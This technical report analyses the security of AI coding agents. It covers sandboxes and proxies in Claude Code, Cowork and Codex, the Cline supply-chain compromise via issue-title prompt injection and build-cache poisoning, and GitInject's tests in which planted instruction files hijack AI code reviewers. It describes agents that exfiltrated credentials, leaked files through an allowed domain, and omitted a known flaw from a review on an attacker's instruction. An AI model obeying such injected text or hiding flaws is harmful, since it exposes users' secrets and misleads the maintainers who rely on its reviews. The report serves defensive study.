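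Zero successes in 720 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. The testers had also tuned their attacks against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted to a newer model might do better. The results also provide little evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on the newer Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, leaving almost none for it to stop.

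PromptArmor showed that the automatic reviewers in both Codex and Claude Code can approve a harmful action, so choosing a product with a reviewing agent isn't enough on its own to prevent one.

### When the user supplies the attack

The red-team exercise of February 2026 exposed a further weakness in checks on intent. The Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an ordinary-looking email asking for help running something, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

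Claude's defenses against injection check for a mismatch between what the user wants and the instructions in some other text. There was no mismatch here, because the user had entered the request. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

Blocking the agent's access to either the credentials folder or the outside address would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's sandbox allows such broad read access by default, so a user who wants both protections should check that the credentials folder is among the denied directories.

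Anthropic has since given auto mode's classifier a category of actions that it should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets to an external destination. The user's intent no longer matters for these actions, but the classifier still has to recognise what the command does. The user can also get around the rule by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, and someone could ask them to do either in a persuasive email.

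After the exercise, employees shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The employees added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A virtual machine for office work

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Most of its users can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic gave it a boundary that doesn't rely on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel, file system and list of running programs. The only parts of the real machine that appear inside it are the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the real machine's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with limited powers for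 that session. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's own login.

In the first version of Cowork, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected prompt or a careless click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

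It also stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness to the host, so that Claude can still respond and help diagnose the fault, but kept running code inside the virtual machine. Because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach, Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. However, the Git flaws in Claude Code and Codex were in harnesses running outside the sandbox, and Cowork's harness is now exposed to similar mistakes. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some need to communicate with programs there, and lets administrators decide which to enable.

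Willison chose the same division from the start for a set of prototype sandboxes, running the agent on the host and sending its commands to a separate Linux machine. An agent inside its own sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and Willison finds the boundary easier to audit when the agent is outside it. The two positions are compatible if the harness on the host is simple and treats everything from the project as hostile.

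A compromised agent could still damage the shared folder, so Cowork offers three ways to share one: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The software must also find the target of a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) before checking whether the path is permitted. Otherwise, a link inside an approved folder could give access to files outside it.

### The leak through an approved domain

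Cowork's egress proxy only let out requests to domains on an approved list. The list included Anthropic's API at api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't function without it. An outside party then reported to Anthropic that an attacker could steal files using this entry alone.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder. It contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's file-storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the files reached the attacker's account even though the virtual machine had worked as designed.

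Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that domain, though it had thought of the list as a set of safe places to send data. If the online shop allows GitHub so that its agent can download code, it may also have allowed uploads to a stranger's repository. Docker's sandboxes have this limit too, according to daily.dev's summary of a post on Docker's site. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish the shop's GitHub account from anyone else's.

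Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something on the agent's behalf. The check has to happen on the user's machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

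Keeping the user's own keys out of the sandbox wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the attacker supplied the key. The fix checks whose account will receive the data, but it covers only one domain, and every other allowed domain would need its own check. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained administrator rights there could presumably interfere with it.

Anthropic also concludes from the episode that the parts a company builds itself tend to be the weakest. Its custom proxy failed, but the existing virtual-machine software and kernel filters it used held. Those have survived years of attacks on other products.

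### Process sandbox or virtual machine

Claude Code's sandbox and Cowork's virtual machine suit different users, and the stronger boundary costs more.

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Cowork's virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Its own |
| Files that commands can read | The whole computer, apart from denied directories | The shared folders |
| Files that commands can change | The workspace | The shared folders, within the chosen mode |
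| Exceptions | The user or auto mode can approve one command at a time | Users and administrators choose in advance what to share |
| Start-up cost | Low | A full boot |
| What the user must understand | Shell commands | Which folder to share |

A flaw in a shared kernel could let a command escape, whereas an attacker in a virtual machine would also have to break the software that separates the machine from the host. Virtual machines' slower start-up matters less than it once did. Pillar Security examined 14 sandboxes for coding agents and found small cloud-based virtual machines that start in about 150 milliseconds, compared with about 90 for one container service. Cowork's troubles suggest that reliability and compatibility with other software are the larger drawbacks.

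Cowork's virtual machine also makes the agent harder for companies to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can't see inside the virtual machine, where all the agent's commands run, and detects only a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between an agent that its security team can watch and one that is better confined.

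### Codex's defaults and the ways around them

By default, OpenAI's Codex is close to Claude Code with its sandbox on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates two settings that users often confuse. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In a version-controlled project, the recommended combination lets Codex edit files and run commands in the workspace with the network off, and requires it to ask before it goes further. Turning off the approval prompts but keeping the sandbox is much safer than full access, which removes both.

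OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes further protections in Codex. Even inside a writable workspace, Codex keeps the .git folder and its own settings folder read-only, which stops an agent from planting Git settings or changing its own permissions. Web searches use a stored index by default, so the agent reads fewer live pages that an attacker might control. The cloud version provides secrets during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts.

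Codex has a proxy that restricts traffic to approved domains, but it is off by default. If a developer turns on network access without enabling the proxy, every command gets an unrestricted connection.

Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a middle course between frequent prompts and full access. The reviewer handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so routine commands run inside the sandbox without review. Claw Times reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests. In one internal sample, it rejected seven of 720 requests. This 99% approval rate is even higher than that of Claude Code's human users, but an approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checks requests.

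*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways around the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most of them, a program outside the sandbox ran a file that the agent had written, as can happen with Docker's shared folders. In Cursor, for instance, an agent could alter a project's copy of the Python interpreter, which the editor's Python extension then ran without a sandbox.

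Other escapes exploited gaps in the sandbox design. Antigravity's macOS profile blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete. Codex treated a Git command as safe because of its name, although some of the command's options had side effects. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's background service, which has privileges on the machine that the agents lacked. The Cursor and Codex flaws now have fixes. Google accepted the Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit.

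Cohen and colleagues work for a company that sells monitoring for these handoffs, but their examples support the argument. Antigravity and Claude Code both use Seatbelt on macOS, so a proven mechanism protects well only if its policy is strict.

### Adding a sandbox from outside

Developers can contain an agent with a separate tool instead of accepting the boundary that comes with it. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, which Amiet (2026) wrote for Kudelski Security in November, compares four such tools: nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox. They differ from one another in the same way that Claude Code and Cowork do.

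Nono and OpenShell restrict processes on a shared kernel. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits files and system calls and blocks every outbound connection not declared in its policy file. Nono enforces its limits through the kernel for the life of the process. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a newer feature that gives each tool call its own narrow permissions. In TNG's test, nono on Linux couldn't block access to an individual secrets file in a folder the agent was allowed to read, and its network limits needed careful configuration.

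Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Docker filters traffic through a proxy on the host, which adds credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them. Microsandbox similarly gives the agent placeholders instead of the real keys.

A virtual machine keeps the agent off the host, but it doesn't make it safe to give the agent a powerful key. decodebytes points out that much of the damage agents do comes from well-meant use of access they already have, such as deleting a production database, and recommends also restricting the agent's permissions inside the virtual machine. For the refund fix, the developer could run the agent in a virtual machine, share only the payment repository, and give the agent no database password.

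## The Cline compromise: from an issue title to a published package

An agent in a build pipeline usually runs unattended, so no one is there to read a permission prompt or notice an odd command. Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. In December 2025, its developers put an agent in their own pipeline to sort the issues that users filed. Two months later, someone used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release an altered version of its command-line tool.

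### From the first report to the altered package

Cline added the issue agent on 21 December. It ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, and started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. Later that month, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use the agent to reach the tokens Cline needed to publish its software (*Clinejection*, 2026). Khan reported this privately on 1 January. He also sent several emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number.

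Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone published version 2.3.0 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, using a token that Cline thought it had revoked. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the compromised package differed from the previous release only by an added post-install script, a command that npm runs automatically after installing a package. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) put the number of downloads at about 4,000. This is close to Cline's normal traffic for eight hours, and npm's count includes downloads by automated builds as well as by people. Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick"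 in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Likhith, of the security firm StepSecurity, warned that OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with access to a user's files and credentials. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the altered package never started this service, and thought the attack resembled a prank. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to install, but a post-install script can run any command, including one that steals credentials.

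### A stranger's text and a shell

Cline intended issue titles as data for the agent to sort, but its pipeline inserted them directly into the agent's prompt, which left the agent open to prompt injection. Khan tested this on a separate copy of the repository, using an issue title that looked like a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline, but the code was in a fork, a copy of the repository that any GitHub user can make. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts were made.

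Cline could have stopped the attack at this step by requiring a maintainer to approve each outsider's issue before the agent read it. That would have removed most of the benefit of the agent, which was meant to give strangers a first response without taking up a maintainer's time. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recommends never inserting issue titles directly into a prompt. Snyk, a security company that has a partnership with Cline, is right that inserting them is bad practice, but avoiding it wouldn't have been enough, because the agent would still have had to read the issue to sort it.

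The injected instruction was dangerous because the agent could run shell commands. Installing a package runs the package's own scripts, so the code ran before the model could inspect it. Cline had assumed the agent would do only its narrow job, but gave it tools that could do almost anything on the machine. Cline now describes this setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

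Removing the agent's shell and file-writing tools would have broken the attack chain with little loss of function. Khan suggests limiting such an agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needs. It could no longer run the code to reproduce a bug, but it could still label an issue or ask for more detail. A stranger might still have tricked it into posting a foolish comment, but a maintainer could have deleted that.

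### The cache between the jobs

An attacker who got this far controlled one temporary machine. Cline had restricted the job's GitHub token to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not be used to push code. The only other secret the attacker could reach directly was the model's API key. The publishing tokens belonged to the nightly release, a separate job that ran on another machine.

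The two jobs shared a build cache. GitHub starts each job on a clean machine, which would normally have to download all the project's dependencies again. A cache keeps those files between runs and stores each entry under a name that later jobs use to find it. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, access depends on the branch a job runs on, regardless of which job it is. The issue agent and the nightly release both ran on the main branch, so the agent could write files that the release would load and run.

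Restricting the GitHub token didn't prevent this because the cache uses a different credential. In a proposal to improve the cache, GitHub acknowledged that every run received this credential automatically, whatever permissions the project had set for the job. A maintainer who saw "read-only" in the settings could reasonably have concluded that the job couldn't affect anything else.

Khan had once made the same assumption. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) recounts that a tool for finding vulnerable pipelines kept flagging jobs that ran strangers' code with a read-only token and no secrets. Khan thought these were false alarms until realising that such jobs could affect other jobs through the cache. GitHub describes the same route in the documentation for CodeQL, its code scanner.

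Cline still had one protection, because GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry and the agent's job had no permission to delete one. But when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub discards the least recently used entries. An attacker could fill the cache with junk to force out the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same names. This was much harder when GitHub removed the excess only once a day. GitHub began removing the excess immediately on 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent.

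The nightly job looked for a cache entry whose name contained a fingerprint of the project's dependency list. According to a comment in the configuration, the job would reuse the files only if the list matched exactly. The fingerprint covers the list and not the cached files, so a match does not verify their integrity, and an attacker could store anything under the expected name. The agents in *Plugin4Shell* made a similar mistake when they requested a plug-in by its hash and never checked what arrived.

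The control for this step of the attack is to install dependencies afresh in any job that can publish. This would have taken Cline a few extra minutes a night. GitHub already advises that every job should be able to work without its cache, and Cline's production release did work without one. Cline has since removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials.

GitHub has also made this attack harder against other projects. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change, in effect since June, that stops jobs an outsider can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache. It would have covered Cline's issue agent. Some legitimate jobs can no longer save their caches either, so their owners need a separate trusted job to save them. Scheduled jobs can still write to the cache, so an agent that processes new issues every night could still poison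 it.

In September, GitHub added a setting called cache-mode (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*). GitHub's proposal for the setting let a project give each job write, read or no access to the cache, with write as the default. A project that keeps the default gets no extra protection. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe a path similar to the one used against Cline, from an issue-labelling agent through the cache towards OpenAI's Codex package.

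### Nightly tokens with production powers

Cline's nightly job, which published early versions of the software for testers, held three tokens that could also publish production releases. One was for npm, and the other two were for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions.

The limits came from how the registries define what a token can do. The two extension registries tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline published both kinds of release as versions of the same package.

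Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. That rule protected the production job, but anyone with a publishing token could bypass the job and upload a package from their own computer. The nightly job therefore needed at least as much protection as the production job, but it loaded its dependencies from a cache that a stranger could alter.

Khan recommends publishing nightly releases under a separate package name and publisher, with tokens that work only there. With this separation, the attacker could still have reached people who install nightly releases, but not production users. Testers would have to switch to the new package, and maintainers would have another set of accounts to manage.

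### How the attacker probably got the token

An attacker could have used this chain to steal the tokens, but that doesn't prove anyone did. Cline's post-mortem explains how the attack could work, but not how the npm token leaked. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.

Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. A routine clean-up step had failed with no output, which is a known sign of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate cache attacks. The failures are good evidence that someone tampered with the cache. Khan called the issue agent "the most obvious path" but could not confirm that the attacker had entered through it.

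Michael Bargury then used Raptor, a security tool that runs on Claude Code, to find a likely entry point. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue, number 8904, that he recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published the flaw. Its title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the account's fork. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

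The wording closely followed the titles in Khan's test repository, which had been public. Bargury concluded that the attacker had copied the technique from there, and Khan later agreed. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes an update in which Khan says a different actor found the test repository, attacked Cline directly and obtained the credentials. Keeping the repository private would have prevented the copying with almost no effort, although other researchers had already described the same kind of misconfiguration.

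The record supports some steps better than others.

| Step | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Issue 8904 contained a hostile title | The agent followed it |
| Cache poisoning | Nightly jobs failed in a way that matches Cacheract | Issue 8904 led to the failures |
| Token theft | Someone without authorisation had a working npm token by 17 February | The token leaked from a nightly job |
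| Publication | Cline's npm account published version 2.3.0 | The person who opened issue 8904 was responsible |

Bargury's high confidence in the whole account, from the issue to the altered package, seems too strong for the later steps. Bargury could not recover the script that the hostile package would have downloaded. Bargury also dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared, but if the attacker went through the cache, the tokens could not have leaked until the next nightly job, which was due about 22 hours later.

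Bargury's earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, called issue 8904 the "confirmed" entry point while the investigation was still under way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) more cautiously records that someone "reportedly exploited" the agent. The copied title and the failures a few days later still make Bargury's explanation much more likely than an unrelated leak, but settling the question would require logs from the agent's run and the nightly jobs.

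The attacker's identity and motive are also unknown. Bargury thinks it was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the payload was harmless and the same account had just tested a repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for vulnerabilities. That fits the evidence, but the attacker may simply have made little use of a valuable token.

### The token that survived the clean-up

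Cline responded quickly on 9 February but left the exposed npm token active. It replaced the tokens for the two extension registries, then deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked the result on npm's management page for the organisation, which did not list the exposed token and showed no active tokens.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked. Khan passed the warning to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token. After the altered release, Cline admitted that Khan had been right and that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

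An unknown actor published the package on 17 February, eight days after Khan's disclosure. Snyk writes that the actor "exploited the same flaw", but Cline had already removed the agent by then, so the attacker needed only the token. Closing the path through which a credential leaked does not invalidate copies that were already taken.

Cline could have prevented the release by checking, after the clean-up, that npm rejected the exposed token. This would have taken minutes, provided Cline had kept a copy or fingerprint to identify the token. Its new procedure requires this kind of check instead of relying on the dashboard.

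Cline also audited every release from 21 December to 17 February. It compared the npm packages file by file with the source code and traced each editor extension to an authorised pipeline run. It found no other unauthorised release. Cline was fortunate, because an altered extension would have reached developers through automatic updates.

### Publishing without a stored token

Cline now publishes to npm only through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one online service verify an identity issued by another. A project's maintainers tell npm which repository and pipeline may publish its package. When that pipeline runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. The pipeline sends the statement to npm, which checks it and grants short-lived permission to publish. This leaves no permanent npm token for the project to store or revoke, or for an attacker to steal.

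Accounts differ on when Cline began publishing with OIDC. Cline lists it among the improvements it made after the incident, but Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases had used it. The package metadata that Plate examined suggests that Cline had turned on OIDC without turning off publishing with ordinary tokens, which would explain the difference. The old token still worked, so the attacker could publish without using OIDC, the safer method.

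The important part of the fix was therefore to make OIDC the only way to publish. The drawback is that a maintainer can't use a stored token to release an urgent patch by hand when the pipeline is down.

OIDC also made the altered release easier to spot. A package published this way can carry an attestation, a signed record that links it to a source commit and pipeline run. Version 2.3.0 had none, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it within 14 minutes, but the release remained available for nearly eight hours. Plate advises users to check whether a new version has lost its attestation, but they can practically do this by hand only for packages they install directly. Most projects also depend on hundreds of other packages, which need automated checks.

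Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. StepSecurity sells a check that by default blocks packages less than two days old. Two days would have been long enough to avoid the compromised Cline release. The delay also applies to urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

OIDC doesn't help if an attacker controls the job that is allowed to publish. In May 2026, someone attacked TanStack, a group of open-source web development libraries, through a job that ran automatically on pull requests. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker poisoned the shared cache and waited for the release job to restore it. The malware then published packages through OIDC, without stealing any npm token. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026) notes that the permission settings again didn't cover the cache, so even a job marked read-only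 could write to it.

The TanStack attack shows why Cline also needed to remove the cache from its release jobs. With OIDC alone, an attacker inside the nightly job could still have published a malicious version while the job ran, probably with a valid attestation, but could not have kept the credential and used it weeks later.

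## Live tests of AI code reviewers: GitInject

Cline's agent only sorted issues. Many other projects run an agent in the pipeline to review pull requests, so the agent reads code and explanations written by the people whose work it checks. In September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub (the files that define a pipeline's jobs) used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude in a pipeline. Another 2,200 used OpenAI's equivalent, and 1,600 used Google's.

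In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) collected these figures and attacked such agents on GitHub's real infrastructure. They found that an outsider could often control a reviewer by adding an instruction file to the pull request it was reviewing.

### How a test runs

GitInject is an open-source program that creates a public repository for each test. It installs a real workflow there, with source code and any secrets the workflow needs, then opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject waits for the job to finish, checks what happened and deletes the repository.

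The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suits every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, running each attack five times per model. Of these combinations, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

For most attacks, GitInject determines the outcome by checking the repository, for example by looking for a stolen token in a public comment. A hijacked agent can't influence that check. A flaw that the reviewer failed to report leaves no such trace, so a language model judged those reviews against written criteria, and the researchers checked every verdict.

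The attacker in these tests can do only what any GitHub user can, such as open a pull request or post a comment. The researchers also assume that the agent starts without a maintainer's approval, though many projects require it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two obstacles to such an attack: by default, only someone with write access to the repository can trigger a run, and GitHub withholds a public project's secrets, which normally include the key for the model, from pull requests that come from a fork.

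A project can relax the first rule in its settings and avoid the second by choosing a different trigger. The researchers changed the trigger in Google's workflow, using an option that Google documents with a security warning. Their results therefore apply best to projects that have deliberately opened automated review to outsiders, and much less to the typical project among those 30,300 files.

### Guidance from the author under review

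Suppose the online shop has opened its reviewer to everyone, and the stranger who reported the refund bug now submits a pull request that fixes the refund code and adds a file named CLAUDE.md. The workflow first runs a checkout step, which copies the project onto the pipeline's machine as it would look after the merge. The stranger's file is therefore in the folder when Claude Code starts, and the harness loads it as the owner's guidance before the review begins, although nobody at the shop has accepted it.

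Codex does the same with AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI with GEMINI.md. Anthropic's component even tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

Pipelines usually guard against hostile pull requests by running a stranger's code without secrets or elevated privileges. This precaution offers less protection here because the instruction file contains only prose, and the agent that acts on that prose already holds a token.

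As a control, the researchers put the same instructions in the pull request's description. They could make fourteen comparisons among models on which an instruction-file attack had worked. In ten, the attack worked through the file but not through the description. An attack meant to steal the key for Google's model succeeded in every run against all three Gemini models when placed in GEMINI.md, but failed in every run when placed in the description.

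The exact wording of the attacks mattered little. The researchers had a model rewrite two of them in ten ways each and tested every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of the versions worked when placed in the file, but none worked when placed in the description.

Isbarov and colleagues explain the gap by separating the model from the harness. A model can learn to refuse commands in a description, but the harness controls whether the file is loaded, and once it is, the model can't tell a stranger's guidance from the owner's. They say the file has an operator's authority and the description has only a user's. Message roles can't fully explain the result for Codex, which gives instruction files the same "user" role as the prompt. GPT-5 still followed only the file's instructions, so the way the harness introduces the text probably matters too.

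The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model.

| Model | Attacks through a description or issue | Attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
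| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Both instruction-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models and failed on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the test. The problem may not be disappearing with newer models, though, since both attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test.

The table leaves out an attack called denial of wallet, which worked against every model the researchers tried it on, including Opus 4.7. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and gets the agent to write a very long answer, and the project's owner pays for both. With Opus 4.7, each pull request cost $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred of them would cost the owner between $32 and $111, so for most companies this attack is a nuisance compared with the others.

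### Evidence on newer models

The newest models in GitInject's results are Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three are older than some of the models that Trajectory Labs tested for Anthropic in July 2026. Other researchers have tested newer models with hostile project files, but on different tasks.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, along with two other models in an agent called OpenCode. They asked the agents to complete code in real C and C++ projects and planted an instruction file that described safety checks as bad engineering. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of 204 comparisons between code written with and without the hostile file, only one version was secure. Those 30 cases split evenly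 between the two versions, as expected by chance.

That is mildly encouraging about Sonnet 5.5, but each task ran only once per condition. The agents were also writing code, and a model that keeps a safety check in its own code might still obey a file that tells it not to mention a missing check in someone else's code.

Two other studies found larger effects. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), malicious instructions in skill files raised the average attack success rate from 0.5% to 45%, and susceptibility varied about fivefold between models. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on poisoned repositories. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the highest attack success rates, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted both of GitInject's instruction files, so passing those two tests is weak evidence that a model resists hostile files in general.

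### Stealing a token through the review

In GitInject's theft attacks, the agent finds a credential on the pipeline's machine and includes it in its review, where anyone can read it. The easiest target is the job's GitHub token, which the checkout step normally saves in the project's .git folder so later steps can use Git without logging in.

Sandbox and network limits stopped three simpler attempts. For example, the sandbox hid the token from the commands the agent ran, and network rules blocked connections to outside servers. Neither limit covered a copy of the token in the project folder or a comment on the pull request. Like the approved domain in Cowork, the comment is a channel the agent needs for its normal work.

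The key for Google's model was harder to reach because Gemini CLI removes it from the environment of any command it starts. But the parent process still had the key, and the command specified in GEMINI.md recovered it from there.

Attacks through issues were less effective, and only one succeeded. It used Cline's sample workflow, which lets anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request led the agent, running GPT-4o mini, to publish a list of the owner's private repositories.

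### Flaws the reviewer fails to report

Another group of attacks manipulates the reviewer's judgement rather than targeting credentials. In GitInject's example, a pull request adds code to protect web forms against forged requests by comparing a secret value from the form with the expected one. A comment describes the comparison as taking constant time, but it stops at the first wrong character, so an attacker could work out the secret piece by piece by measuring response times.

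The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md with a section on review scope that tells the reviewer not to flag comparisons in security code because a separate security team checks those. Claude followed the rule, described the comparison as appropriate and raised only points unrelated to security. In a run without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

Removing tools can't stop attacks that make the agent miss a flaw, because the agent only has to leave a sentence out of its review. That requires only the ability to read code and write a comment, which the agent needs to review anything. Stealing a token requires something unusual, such as running a command that reads the .git folder, and a project can take that command away. Malicious instructions would also be hard to filter out, since legitimate instruction files also limit what a reviewer should comment on.

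An attacker can also manipulate the reviewer's judgement without an instruction file. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) used misleading descriptions and commit messages to get 32 of 33 known flaws past AI reviewers. The reviewers caught the flaws again once the researchers removed that text. Simple attempts to bias the reviewers had failed, and the researchers found the successful descriptions by testing versions against a private copy of the review pipeline until one passed. GitInject's failed attacks through descriptions therefore don't show that descriptions are safe, because a model that ignores a stranger's commands may still accept a stranger's false argument.

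In the code-writing study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Claude Code named the suspicious instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode rarely did. In 18 OpenCode sessions, the model described the file as an attack in its private reasoning, but only four of the final messages mentioned the file. Spotting the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. Security was worse in three of those sessions than in the results without the file, and better in two.

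### What each defence costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the reviewer five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and checking that a fix works. A good defence makes fewer attacks succeed without reducing the number of tasks completed.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that remain |
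|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/5 | 9/9 | All |
| No stored checkout token | 5/5 | 6/9 | Four on judgement, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
| Fewer tools | 4/5 | 5/9 | Four on judgement, denial of wallet |
| No Markdown files in the checkout | 4/5 | 3/9 | Two through the description, denial of wallet |
| No permission to merge | 4/5 | 9/9 | All |
| Trusted authors only | 4/5 | 0/9 | None of the nine |
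| Cheap combination: no stored token, fewer tools, no Markdown files | 4/5 | 2/9 | One on judgement through the description, denial of wallet |
| Full combination: cheap combination plus trusted authors only | 3/5 | 0/9 | None of the nine |

Telling the checkout step not to save its token takes one line and had no downside in these tests. It blocks three thefts, and the researchers recommend it to every project that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which was never in the .git folder.

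Removing shell commands also stops the theft of the Gemini key, but the reviewer can no longer do the one ordinary task that needs a shell. Removing Markdown files (the format of CLAUDE.md and similar files) blocks every instruction-file attack in the set, including those on the reviewer's judgement, but it also stops the agent from reviewing changes to documentation or to the project's own instructions.

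The combination that preserves most of the reviewer's function completes four of the five tasks. Two of its parts each lose one task when used alone, so they probably lose the same one. For a project that wants automated review of outsiders' work, this combination looks like the best trade-off in the table. A misleading description can still get a flaw past the reviewer, though, so a favourable review shouldn't count as an approval.

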